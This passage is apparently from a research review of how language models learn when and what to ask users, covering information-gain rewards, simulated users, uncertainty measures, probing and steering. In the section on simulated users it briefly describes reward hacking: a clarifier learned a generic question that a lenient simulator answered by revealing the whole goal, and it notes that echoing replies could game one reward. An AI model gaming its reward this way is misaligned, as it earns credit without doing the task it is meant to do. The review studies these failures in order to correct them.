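For an agent with accurate probabilities, the average reward for a question can't be negative. A pointless question would earn zero, the same as asking nothing, so the formula doesn't discourage pointless questions. With real networks, a question can earn a negative reward. In one case that Deng and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. One candidate question asked the customer to confirm the exchange. After the reply, the average log-probability of the goal's tokens fell from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of −0.05. Another candidate asked how the customer wished to pay. The reply gave the card number,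 and the average rose to −2.62, a reward of 0.65.

Deng and colleagues attribute the small loss to extra text that lengthens the conversation without adding any information. The network's imperfection therefore creates a small penalty for needless questions. This penalty can have a larger effect than its size suggests, because the program compares eight candidate outputs for the same conversation and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If asking nothing gets a reward of 0 and every question gets about −0.05, the rescaled rewards clearly favor asking nothing.

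The goal descriptions also include details such as the customer's name and postcode. A question that gets the postcode makes the description more probable even if the agent already understands what the customer wants. The reward measures information gain, not the value of information, so it doesn't depend on whether the reply improves the result.

### Simulated users who reveal too much

The reward depends on the customer's reply, which varies with who plays the customer. When Deng and colleagues trained with τ-Bench's standard simulator, which is cooperative, the clarifier soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the customer had any additional information. The simulator responded each time by revealing the next part of the customer's goal.

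The formula explains why this earns a high reward. With the same eight equally likely goals, suppose that a lenient customer answers a vague question by stating the whole goal. That reply has probability 1 given the true goal and 1/8 overall, so the reward is log 8 = 2.08 nats. This is three times the reward for the specific question about exchanges and refunds, and the clarifier can earn it without identifying what information is missing.

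Deng and colleagues therefore trained against a strict simulator, which answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all." A customer with any of the eight goals would give that reply, so the two terms of the reward are equal and the vague question earns no reward. The simulator is also instructed to reply "Who are you talking to?" when the clarifier copies placeholder text from its own prompt instead of writing a question.

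Li and colleagues, who trained the model that asked about the period in the carryforward case, also used a strict simulator. The simulator answers only the one point the question raises and pushes back on vague questions. It never mentions figures, because they could give away the answer.

The vague question could have come from an agent that didn't know what the customer wanted, since such an agent would also ask an open question if it expected a full answer. But with a lenient simulator, the reward can't distinguish that agent from one that has learned a single all-purpose question. A strict simulator rules out the all-purpose question, but not specific stock questions, such as asking about payment whenever a customer mentions an exchange.

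### What the clarifier gained

The clarifier was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and the agent was Qwen3-8B. Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier only on shop tasks. They tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, this time with the cooperative simulator.

| Clarifier | Shop: success (%) | Airline: success (%) | Average (%) | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
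| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on log P(g \| h, q, y) alone | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |

The gain from 15.4% to 17.8% amounts to about two more completed tasks in the shop and one or two in the airline. There was little room for more, since the agent completed only 18.0% of tasks even when the customer stated the full goal at the start. Repeating the test with four other agents gave better evidence. Success rose in both domains for all five agents, from 23.6% to 27.3% on average.

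The drop from 4.2 turns to 1.3 is clearer. The untrained clarifier asked about three times as often without helping. We would expect a model that asks only when it has something to learn to ask less and succeed more, but we would expect the same of a model that had merely learned where information is usually missing in customer-service conversations.

The judge in the fourth row is a language model that ranked candidate questions by quality and relevance. Training on its scores worked as well as training on information gain for the shop tasks, but on the airline tasks the agent did worse than with no clarifier. Perhaps the judge gave higher scores to questions that sounded good, and the clarifier learned a style that suited the shop tasks. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the airline score of 8.0% is only four tasks out of 50, and an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier also scored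 8.0% there.

The five-point difference in the last row is puzzling, because leaving out log P(g | h) should not change how the questions are ranked. The term subtracts the same number from the reward for every question about the same conversation, and the program compares only those questions with each other. The difference must come from how the version without the term scored silence, or from chance. If it came from silence, then much of what the clarifier learned about when to ask came from fixing the reward for silence at zero.

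Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reran the same clarifier in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* and found a larger gain, from 17.4% without it to 22.9% with it. They also classified 19,022 steps from τ-Bench by where the missing information was. It was in the shop's or airline's records, rules or tools in 89.1% of cases, and had to come from the customer in the other 10.9%. An agent in this setting is often unsure what to do next without being unsure what the customer wants.

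### Labels for when to ask, information gain for what to ask

Li and colleagues call their method CIGAsk. It rewards the final answer with its F1 score, from 0 to 1, and adds two terms.

The first is a version of information gain that uses the correct answer in place of the user's goal. A frozen reference model, whose weights don't change during training, computes the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 nats. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, so the question receives 0.42. They also limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats, so the term stays between −0.15 and 0.6. Because the term depends on the correct answer, asking "Which year?" would receive nothing if the company had reported the same amount in both years, whereas Deng and colleagues would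 still reward that question.

The second term is a bonus that depends on annotators' labels:

| Annotators' label | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model gets the bonus for agreeing with the annotators, whatever it believes. Suppose they marked a request as ambiguous, but the model is certain which year the user means, and is right. Before the program rescales the terms, answering at once earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while asking first earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, even though the model learns nothing from the reply. The other reward terms do favour asking when the model is uncertain. If the annotators marked a request as clear but the model finds two answers equally likely, guessing earns 0.5 on average. Asking earns 1 for the right answer and about 0.2 for information, minus 0.3 for contradicting the label, which makes 0.9. Training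 therefore pushes the model to ask both when it is uncertain and when a request resembles those that annotators mark as ambiguous.

Li and colleagues removed each term in turn and tested the resulting models on the 1,952 requests from PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial documents. All four versions are based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the F1 score on the requests that a model asked about.

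| Extra reward | Asks: ambiguous (%) | Asks: clear (%) | Selectivity (points) | F1, all requests | F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87.3 | 26.0 | 61 | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Information gain only | 17.1 | 3.6 | 14 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Label bonus only | 76.3 | 16.7 | 60 | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Neither | 8.7 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.683 | 0.657 |

Almost all of the selectivity came from the labels. The model asked about most ambiguous requests when it received the bonus, with or without the information term, and rarely asked about anything when it didn't. The labels made the model more willing to ask and also better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. By the signal-detection estimate used earlier for CollabLLM, if the version with information gain alone had lowered its threshold until it asked about 87% of ambiguous requests, it would also have asked about roughly 61% of clear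 ones. The version with both terms asked about 26% of clear requests.

Information gain mainly taught the models what to ask, whereas the labels mainly taught them when to ask. Adding information gain raised the F1 score after asking from 0.700 to 0.768 with the labels and from 0.657 to 0.733 without them. The effect was larger in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, where versions with and without the information term asked at similar rates, but the score after asking fell to almost zero without it.

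The effects of information gain and the label bonus overlap. Information gain alone raised selectivity from 5 points to 14, and the label bonus also improved the questions. Without the bonus, about twice as many attempts at a question failed, usually because the model answered its own question in the same response or restated the request without asking anything. The scores after asking also cover different requests for each version of the model, because each version decided when to ask.

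Every figure comes from a single training run. Changing the size of the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the overall F1 score to about 0.70, a bigger drop than removing either term caused. Differences of 0.05 in that score could therefore easily be due to chance, but a fall in the ask rate from 87% to 17% is much harder to explain that way.

The model's selectivity in asking questions came mostly from a training signal that marked whether a human annotator had called each request ambiguous. One would choose this kind of training to build a detector of ambiguous requests. If the selectivity had come from information gain, it would have developed from the effect of users' replies, and uncertainty about what users want would have been a natural explanation for it.

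The ask rate depended on the simulated user as well as the labels. When Li and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a weaker model, the ask rate on ambiguous requests fell from 87% to 46%, even though the bonus for asking stayed the same. In a check of eight cases, the weaker simulator's reply fitted the user's intent only once. When asked which period the user meant, for example, it replied "Fiscal Year 2019", although the intent was the change from the first quarter to the second. An agent that weighs the value of information should ask less when replies are unreliable, but so should any model that training has rewarded less often for asking, whether or not it has a belief about what the user wants.

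### How much a question says about the request

About 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. In a test set of 1,952, that makes about 312 ambiguous requests and 1,640 clear ones. The full version of CIGAsk asks about 87.3% of the ambiguous requests, which is 272 questions, and about 26.0% of the clear ones, which is 426. Only 272 of the 698 questions, or 39%, concern an ambiguous request. The general formula, where p is the share of requests that are ambiguous, is

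P(ambiguous | asks) = 0.873p / (0.873p + 0.260(1 − p)).

With p = 0.5, the result would be 77%. A question from this model raises the probability that the request is ambiguous from 16% to 39%, so it is evidence of ambiguity. But a model can have a selectivity of 61 points and still ask most of its questions about clear requests.

The result varies a lot with the underlying model, even when the reward is the same. When Li and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-9B, the model asked a clarifying question for 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about 83% of its questions would concern ambiguous requests.

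Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had the negative selectivity described earlier when a prompt let it choose whether to ask, so a question from it slightly lowered the probability of ambiguity, from 16% to 13%. An intermediate version, trained to imitate about 1,300 example conversations, never asked, so the positive selectivity appeared during reinforcement learning. The original model may still have been uncertain about users' intents. It may have failed to act on that uncertainty, or the prompt may have encouraged questions unrelated to it.

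Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not seen in training. It asked clarifying questions for 5.6% of the questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% of those in NQ Open, a collection of real searches, so the training didn't create a habit of asking about everything. Neither set has ambiguity labels, so these results can't show whether the model asked mainly about the ambiguous questions.

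They may even be too low. AmbigQA comes from the same collection of searches, and about 60% of its test questions are ambiguous. If NQ Open has a similar share, the model asked about at most 16% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 87% in PACIFIC. It may have learned cues specific to financial tables. Or it may have missed ambiguities because it had no documents to consult here and had learned only one answer to most questions. The questions it did ask were sensible. For "who won oscar for best director this month", it asked which year the user meant, though a model trained on financial tables would have asked that kind of question thousands of times.

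### Rubrics, judges and changes in the next action

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) replaced the single label with a rubric listing every detail they had removed from medical and mathematical questions. During training, a judge model checked each message against the rubric. The model being trained lost 2 points for answering before the last turn and 0.8 for a question that covered nothing on the rubric. It gained 0.8 for a question about some of the missing details and 1 for a question about all of them. It also gained or lost 1 point for its final answer.

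The trained Qwen2.5-7B asked for everything on the rubric before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%, and its accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. But every request it was trained on lacked some information, so the reward always treated an early answer as wrong. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear instructions, its ask rate rose from 64.7% to 94.1% on the vague ones and from zero to 37.5% on the clear ones, so the gap between them shrank from about 65 points to 57. The samples seem to have been tiny, since the reported rates are all multiples of 1/17 for vague tasks and 1/8 for clear ones, but one would expect a change in this direction from training that never rewards answering at once.

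Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, rewarded only the form and quality of questions, not whether the user's task succeeded. A language model scored each question for qualities such as relevance and specificity. Qwen2.5-7B still completed more simulated bookings after training (46.2%, up from 25.6%), and in fewer turns. Deng and colleagues' judge also did well in the shop where the clarifier had trained, despite its poor results elsewhere. Acikgoz and colleagues trained and tested on tasks from the same source, so there is little evidence that the gains would transfer. They also note that their reward doesn't penalise needless questions and might encourage a model to ask too many in other settings.

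*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures information gain without access to the user's goal. After the user replies and the model takes its next action, the method calculates the probability the model assigns to that action. It then replaces the reply with "No information found" and recalculates the probability of the same action. The reward for the question is how much higher the action's average log-probability per token is with the real reply. A question therefore scores well if the model would probably have acted differently without the reply.

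Information gain is the only one of these rewards that concerns the model's own doubts about what to do, but a model can easily earn it for the wrong reasons. Repeating an unexpected reply word for word would score highly, because that action would be very probable with the reply and very improbable without it. The task reward has to prevent this. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.267 across the tests before training, 0.455 after training with both rewards, and only 0.312 after training with information gain alone. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse after training with information gain alone than with no training.

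Kong and colleagues also give information gain less weight when attempts at a task vary in success. With this safeguard, targeted questions made up 58.8% of the highest-scoring tenth of turns, and generic open questions made up 12.4%. Without it, generic questions became much more common, as they had with Deng and colleagues' lenient simulator.

*CLAIM* produces ambiguity labels without human annotators. Five language models answer each request, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Entropy of 0.45 or more counts as a sign that the request needs clarification. A four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 nats, so one differing answer is enough to reach the threshold. Because that answer may reflect a second reading of the request or may just be wrong, another model judges whether the request lacks something essential, and a further model settles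 any disagreement. *CLAIM* then trains Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 examples made this way.

### Whether the reward requires a represented uncertainty

One can argue that if a model trained on information gain earns a high reward, it must represent uncertainty about what the user wants. To reduce uncertainty, the model has to ask about what is uncertain, and to do that reliably in many different conversations, it has to keep track of what is uncertain.

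A theorem by Kong and colleagues seems to help this argument. If a user has one of M equally likely intents and the model identifies the right one with probability 1 − δ, its total information gain must be at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. With four intents and 90% success, that is 1.39 − 0.33 − 0.11 = 0.95 nats. No model can do this well by guessing, so its actions have to depend on what users tell it.

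But the theorem is about how closely actions follow replies, not about what the model represents before it asks. A model can satisfy it perfectly by asking every user the same question ("Which of the four products do you want?") and then doing what the reply says. Such a model doesn't need to estimate anything before asking, and it would ask even if the user had already named the product.

The argument fails because a model can ask about what is uncertain without keeping track of it. As with rewards for whole conversations, the training program does the calculation, and the model only has to learn which questions score well. It could do so by representing the user's possible intents and comparing what each question would reveal about them, or by learning that exchanges in the shop call for a question about payment.

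Several of these methods train a model using a different model's uncertainty. CIGAsk scores each question by how much its answer would inform a frozen reference model. When Li and colleagues scored questions with the current version of the model being trained instead, that model's ask rate on ambiguous requests fell from 87% to 23%, and its selectivity fell from 61 points to 14.

*CLAIM* shows the separation more clearly. Its full procedure has five models answer a request and measures how much they disagree, which gives an explicit measure of uncertainty. The trained model decides in a single pass without one. On two of three tests, it was clearly more accurate at judging whether a request needed clarification than the full procedure that had produced its training data (82% against 72%, and 65% against 60%). The trained model may have developed an internal measure of uncertainty, but recognising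 the kinds of request that other models tend to disagree on would be enough to explain these results.

Li, Zhang and colleagues instead measured uncertainty outside the trained model. In their system, PROUR, a frozen model proposes five readings of the customer's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the predicted actions differ enough, a second model, trained with Deng and colleagues' reward, writes a question for the customer. This second model chooses and words the question but doesn't decide whether to ask, so PROUR's questions to customers come from uncertainty about the goal by design. PROUR raised success on τ-Bench to 28.2%.

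Deng and colleagues' own clarifier is the strongest case for a model that represents its uncertainty. The same network asks the questions and assigns probabilities to the goal, so the information it would need is already in its weights. The reward also depends on the conversation. Asking about payment earns 0.65 when the card number is missing and slightly less than zero when the customer has already given it. A fixed rule about exchanges would therefore earn less than one that checks what the customer has said, which may be why the number of questions fell so far.

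Checking what the customer has said is a step towards tracking uncertainty, but a clarifier could do it with only a checklist of missing details. A checklist records that the payment method is unknown, but not how likely each method is. Suppose a customer has only one gift card on file and has used it for every previous order. If the network already gives that card a probability of 0.95, confirming it adds only log(1 / 0.95) = 0.05 nats to the log-probability of the goal, and the extra text could easily cancel that out. A clarifier with a checklist would still ask about the payment method, while one that tracked probabilities would not. Training could favour tracking probabilities over using a checklist only to the extent that it included customers like this one.

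## Whether asking follows the model's own uncertainty

Knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell us whether it is uncertain when it asks a question, so some researchers have measured its uncertainty separately and checked whether it asks more often when it is more uncertain. This is a more direct test than counting how often the model asks, but every available measure of uncertainty has serious faults.

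### Measures of doubt

Suppose again that a user asks for a company's loss carryforward and the table covers 2018 and 2019. Ali and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. By that measure, a model that gives 2019 a probability of 0.6 but always answers for the more likely year will seem completely certain. A model that is certain which year the user means will still give inconsistent answers if it reads tables badly.

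Token probabilities need only one run, because a model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. When the answer is one word from a short list, these probabilities are the model's confidence in each option. Some companies don't release them, so researchers often ask the model to state a probability for each option instead, usually in a separate run so that the request doesn't affect the answer. The probabilities a model states may not reflect what influenced its answer.

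Agreement and token probabilities also mix doubt about the user's intent with ignorance of the answer. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) tries to separate them with a method called INTENT-SIM. The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy across the groups measures uncertainty about intent. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. It gave "won" in 80% of its simulated answers, so the entropy was 0.72 bits. A model could produce this figure without knowing how many awards Houston won. However, the method covers only the ambiguity that the model's question raises.

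Finally, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) to predict something, such as whether a request is ambiguous.

Researchers commonly use two statistics to judge measures of confidence. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero is best. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a model is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5.

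Zhang and Choi tested whether INTENT-SIM, a measure of a model's uncertainty about what the user means, could identify requests where clarification would improve the answer. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.63 with GPT-3 and 0.57 and 0.50 with two small Llama 2 models, where 0.50 is chance. These models are old, but the scores show that a reasonable measure of uncertainty can be a poor predictor of when a question would help.

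### Ambiguous to a reader or to the model

A request can be ambiguous to a reader without being ambiguous to the model. Tang and colleagues, whose example was the two films of *The Jungle Book*, base a rule on this distinction. Under their rule, a model should abstain if it has learned none of the valid answers, answer if it has learned only one, and ask a clarifying question if it has learned several.

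One method estimates how many answers a model knows by asking it several times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each answer, the model then rewrites the question so that only that answer would be right, and tries to answer the new question. For example, given the answer "Scarlett Johansson", the model should write a question about the 2016 film and then answer it with "Scarlett Johansson". An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the rewritten question.

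Tang and colleagues also tested whether older measures, including INTENT-SIM, could identify the questions to which a given model knows several answers. Most did little better than chance, although earlier researchers had found them good at identifying questions that readers find ambiguous. A measure can therefore match annotators' labels well and still be poor at detecting whether the model itself knows several answers. This matters because many studies of clarifying questions use such labels to decide when a model should ask.

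Stating the rule in the prompt did little to consistently improve models' choices between answering, asking and abstaining. Basing the choice on the list of recovered answers worked better overall. Models may therefore have the relevant knowledge but not use it when they decide whether to ask.

The rule counts answers without weighting them by probability. Under the rule, a model that knows both films should ask even if it is 95% sure that the user means the newer one. An agent that considers the value of information would often just answer.

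### Questions about coloured grids

Reference games largely avoid the problem of missing knowledge, because the model is shown all the possible intents. Ali and colleagues ran their game, which uses three coloured grids, once without questions and once with a prompt requiring the model to ask if it was uncertain. In the second run, GPT-5-mini asked more often about harder items, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about equally often regardless of difficulty.

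The first run shows how well each model did, when it had to answer, on the items that it asked about in the second.

| Model | Asks (%) | Accuracy: all items (%) | Accuracy: items asked about (%) | Agreement: all items (%) | Agreement: items asked about (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13 | 91 | 71 | 99 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, same items | 24 | 77 | 78 | 91 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, full dataset | 24 | 71 | 63 | 92 | 87 |

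The figures imply that GPT-5-mini asked about roughly 42% of the items it would have got wrong and 10% of those it would have got right, so its questions were clearly related to its errors. This also held among items of similar difficulty. On the hardest items, its accuracy was 58% for those it asked about and 87% overall, and on the easiest it was 89% and 98%. Its questions therefore didn't depend only on how similar the grids were in general.

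However, a model can be inaccurate without being in doubt. On the items GPT-5-mini asked about, its repeated answers agreed 96% of the time but were right only 71% of the time, so most of its errors were consistent. The agreement measure may have missed doubt, as it would if an unsure model always picked the option it found likelier. Or some feature of the images, such as two nearly identical shades, may have caused both the errors and the questions.

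The wording of one question from GPT-5-mini suggests real doubt. A speaker had described the target's bottom-right square as grey rather than bluish or greenish. The model asked which grid the speaker meant and explained that none of the bottom-right squares looked "plainly grey". By contrast, one of Qwen's questions only asked the speaker to clarify which grid they meant.

Although Qwen's ask rate was flat, there was a weak relation between its questions and its errors in the full dataset. Its accuracy was 8 points lower on the items it asked about than on all items, and it was lower at every level of difficulty. These figures imply that Qwen asked about 31% of the items it would have got wrong and 21% of those it would have got right. A smaller set, less than a twentieth the size, showed no sign of this relation. In that set, however, Qwen's average confidence, measured by token probabilities,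 was slightly lower on the items it asked about (77%) than on all items (84%).

A researcher's replies to Qwen's questions did not make it more accurate, but agreement among its answers rose from 87% to 90%. Agreement can therefore increase even when a model has learned nothing useful. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked questions, although it had more reason to ask than either of the other models. It was right only 53% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But its answers agreed 88% of the time, so by that measure it had little uncertainty to prompt a question.

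### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person tells a model which of 24 patterned pieces to place. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces, so a description like "the pink piece" may fit more pieces than the person realises. The researchers marked the piece each person meant, then replayed individual turns from recorded games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

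The researchers first compared two measures of confidence on 554 of GPT-4.1's placements, of which 53% were right. Token probabilities gave an average confidence of 97%, with a calibration error of 0.44. When GPT-4.1 was asked in a separate run to state a probability for each piece, its average confidence was 55%, with a calibration error of 0.15. The stated probabilities were more realistic, but the two measures were about equally good at separating right placements from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65.

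Next, they varied how precise the instruction was. The most precise version gave the piece's number, colour and pattern, and the vaguest was "Place the next piece." Between these two, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. The entropy rose as it should, but it was too high for the most precise instruction. An entropy of 1.29 nats is equivalent to an even split between three or four pieces, even though the instruction identified the piece and the model made no errors. As the instructions became vaguer, all three models also more often placed no piece, especially GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

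Adding pieces that looked like the target, by contrast, raised the error rate but barely changed the models' stated beliefs. The instruction stayed the same, for example "place the spiral piece", but the number of spirals changed. Errors rose from 19% when the target was the only piece of its kind to 50% when there were five look-alikes. Poelitz and colleagues compared three sets of pieces, from distinct to confusable, and the entropy of the stated beliefs rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats from one set to the next. If six pieces fit an instruction equally well and nothing else helps to choose between them, the entropy should be 1.79 nats. The models usually placed a piece as readily as they had without the look-alikes.

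The models mostly didn't spread probability across the look-alikes. In 38% of the turns with images, adding look-alikes moved the highest probability to a different piece, usually another of the same kind, and the models gave it almost as much probability as they had given the first. Trouble reading the images can't fully explain this. When the researchers replaced the images with written lists of colours and patterns, look-alikes still caused many more errors, and only GPT-5.5 became less likely to place a piece.

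GPT-4.1 asked a clarifying question in 3.5% of ordinary turns with images, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%, even though between a third and a half of their placements were wrong. GPT-5's stated belief had an average entropy of 0.49 nats when it placed a piece and 0.99 nats when it didn't, usually because it asked a question. That is roughly the difference between an even split between two pieces and an even split among three. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 showed a weaker version of this pattern, but many of their turns without a placement didn't contain a clarifying question.

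The same entropy predicted wrong placements poorly, with AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.66. Flagging every placement with above-median entropy would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. With images, GPT-5 asked more often on turns where the model in the original game had made a mistake (22%) than on turns where that model had been right (11%). With written lists, the rates were 29% and 27%, too close to count as a difference. Because another model made those mistakes, the comparison tests whether GPT-5 asked more often on hard turns, not whether it asked more often when it was uncertain.

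### A loose link or a poor measure

In both reference studies, some models ask more often when they seem less certain, but the relationship is loose. One possible reason is that the measures of uncertainty are noisy. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other variables, because the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If half of the variation in stated entropy were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 between uncertainty and asking would appear as about 0.35, which is what Poelitz and colleagues found for GPT-5 with images.

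*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) independently supports this objection. In the study, models could answer factual multiple-choice questions or decline. Stated confidence helped to predict when a model would decline even after controlling for token probabilities, although token probabilities were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The models' activations contained information about confidence that neither measure captured. A study that relies on one of these measures may therefore underestimate how closely a model's behaviour follows its uncertainty.

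Noise alone doesn't explain the results with look-alikes. The stated belief responded strongly to vague instructions, so it can reflect doubt, but it hardly responded to look-alikes, though these also caused many errors. The simplest explanation is that the models usually didn't doubt which piece the person meant when an instruction sounded specific. If so, their failure to ask more about look-alikes isn't evidence against the idea that uncertainty drives asking, since an agent confident in the wrong piece has no reason to ask. But a model that had only learned to ask about vague wording would behave the same way. Vague wording could also raise the stated entropy, because models were trained on many texts in which people express doubt about vague requests.

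GPT-5-mini provides the best evidence in these studies that asking follows the model's own uncertainty, since it asked questions on the items it was most likely to get wrong, even among items of similar difficulty. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 and weaker still for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. None of it shows that uncertainty causes the questions.

### Signals inside the network

A measure taken from activations could improve on the others in two ways. It could show the model's state during the same run in which the model decides whether to ask, without anyone mentioning uncertainty. Researchers could also change that state directly and see whether the questions change with it.

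*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that handles images and text, to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. For example, "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men. Probe accuracy was 77.2% on a dataset where the right response to an ambiguous question was to ask for clarification, and 93.8% on one where the right response was to give an answer for each possible person or object. Guessing would have scored 50% on both.

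The second result probably depends a lot on how the questions were worded. A classifier given only the question's text reached 83.7% accuracy. In a test on the training data, the probe reached 88.8% at the network's earliest layer, before most of the processing that combines picture and question. In the first dataset, the text-only classifier reached only 59.2%, and the probe's accuracy rose from about 64% at the earliest layer to 80% at a later one. The network therefore seems to compute something about whether the picture settles what the question refers to.

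This is still not evidence that the model is uncertain. The ambiguity labels came from human annotations, so the probe learned to predict what is ambiguous to a reader. Probes on two other models did about as well, which suggests that the signal reflects the question and picture rather than the state of a particular model. Riedler and colleagues used the probe on Qwen3-VL to decide when all three models should ask, so for the other two the decision depended on another model's activations.

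The signal also doesn't make the models ask. Without special instructions, all three almost never requested clarification, although a probe could detect the ambiguity in their activations. A probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Su and Cardie found a similar problem in models' outputs, which often labelled questions as ambiguous without asking about them.

Riedler and colleagues changed the models' activations using a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between activations for responses that asked a question or listed several possibilities and activations for responses that committed to one reading, then added that difference to the model's activations as it wrote. On the clarification dataset, with steering alone, every model asked for clarification on fewer than 20% of ambiguous questions. Qwen3-VL asked on 3% with steering alone,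 44% with only an instruction to ask if the question was ambiguous, and 92% with both.

Steering therefore affects whether a model asks, probably by changing its style of response rather than a belief. Across both datasets, steering combined with the instruction led the models to ask or list possibilities on 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones. When the probe decided whether to steer towards or away from such responses, the rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%. This made the system much more selective, but the researchers had built in the link between ambiguity and asking, so the result doesn't show that the models already contain one.

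Kumaran and colleagues come closer to the evidence needed, but they studied when models decline to answer rather than when they ask. They first tested whether a model's confidence predicted when it would decline, controlling for the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find the relevant facts, and features of its topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as these other factors. They then steered Gemma 3 27B using the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. The model declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

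Even here, the intervention might act on the model's decision to answer or decline instead of on its confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to declining, so the difference they added might include a tendency to decline as well as confidence in the answer. In a further analysis, steering worked mainly by moving probability from declining to the answers, but that shift is very close to the decision itself.

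A similar test for clarifying questions would need requests that are worded the same way but leave the model more uncertain in some cases than in others. For example, a question about a film's cast might have two known answers in one case and only one in another. Researchers could look for the difference in activations between cases where the model's belief is evenly split and cases where it favors one answer, then add that difference to the model's activations without changing the request. If the model then asked about a request it had been ready to answer, and its probabilities for the possible intents became more even, doubt would be a much better explanation than wording. None of these studies has run this test. Failing to find such a difference would not show that the model lacks doubt, because a network might represent doubt in a form that no simple difference can capture.

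### How people read questions and hedges

People who work with a model have to judge from its messages whether it is in doubt. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle, with each person seeing one of five versions. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions and decided, for each turn, whether to accept the model's placement. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

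| What participants saw | Accepted right placements (%) | Accepted wrong placements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| Message describing the placed piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Description, with hedges where the model's stated entropy was high | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8 | 30.1 |

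With the original messages, people accepted wrong placements as readily as right ones. A precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. In the third version, the researchers added doubt to the messages for about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. This made people about as good at telling right placements from wrong ones as those who could see the board.

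No real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which placements were wrong. The fourth version added a hedge whenever the entropy of the model's stated belief exceeded 1.34 nats. Of the 42 placements it marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so marking them at random would have worked almost as well. People accepted fewer of the right placements that carried a hedge (49%, down from 87%) and more of the wrong placements that didn't (62%, up from 56%). They may have assumed the model was sure when it didn't hedge, though this increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

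A clarifying question could mislead people in the same way if they take it as a sign that the model has found everything that was unclear. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers, and two of the three that each participant received broke a stated requirement. In one case, the user wanted to install the lock personally and had a deadline of one week. The assistant recommended a lock that the user could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

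People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, instead of 81. They accepted 60% of the answers when the flaw concerned a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another part.

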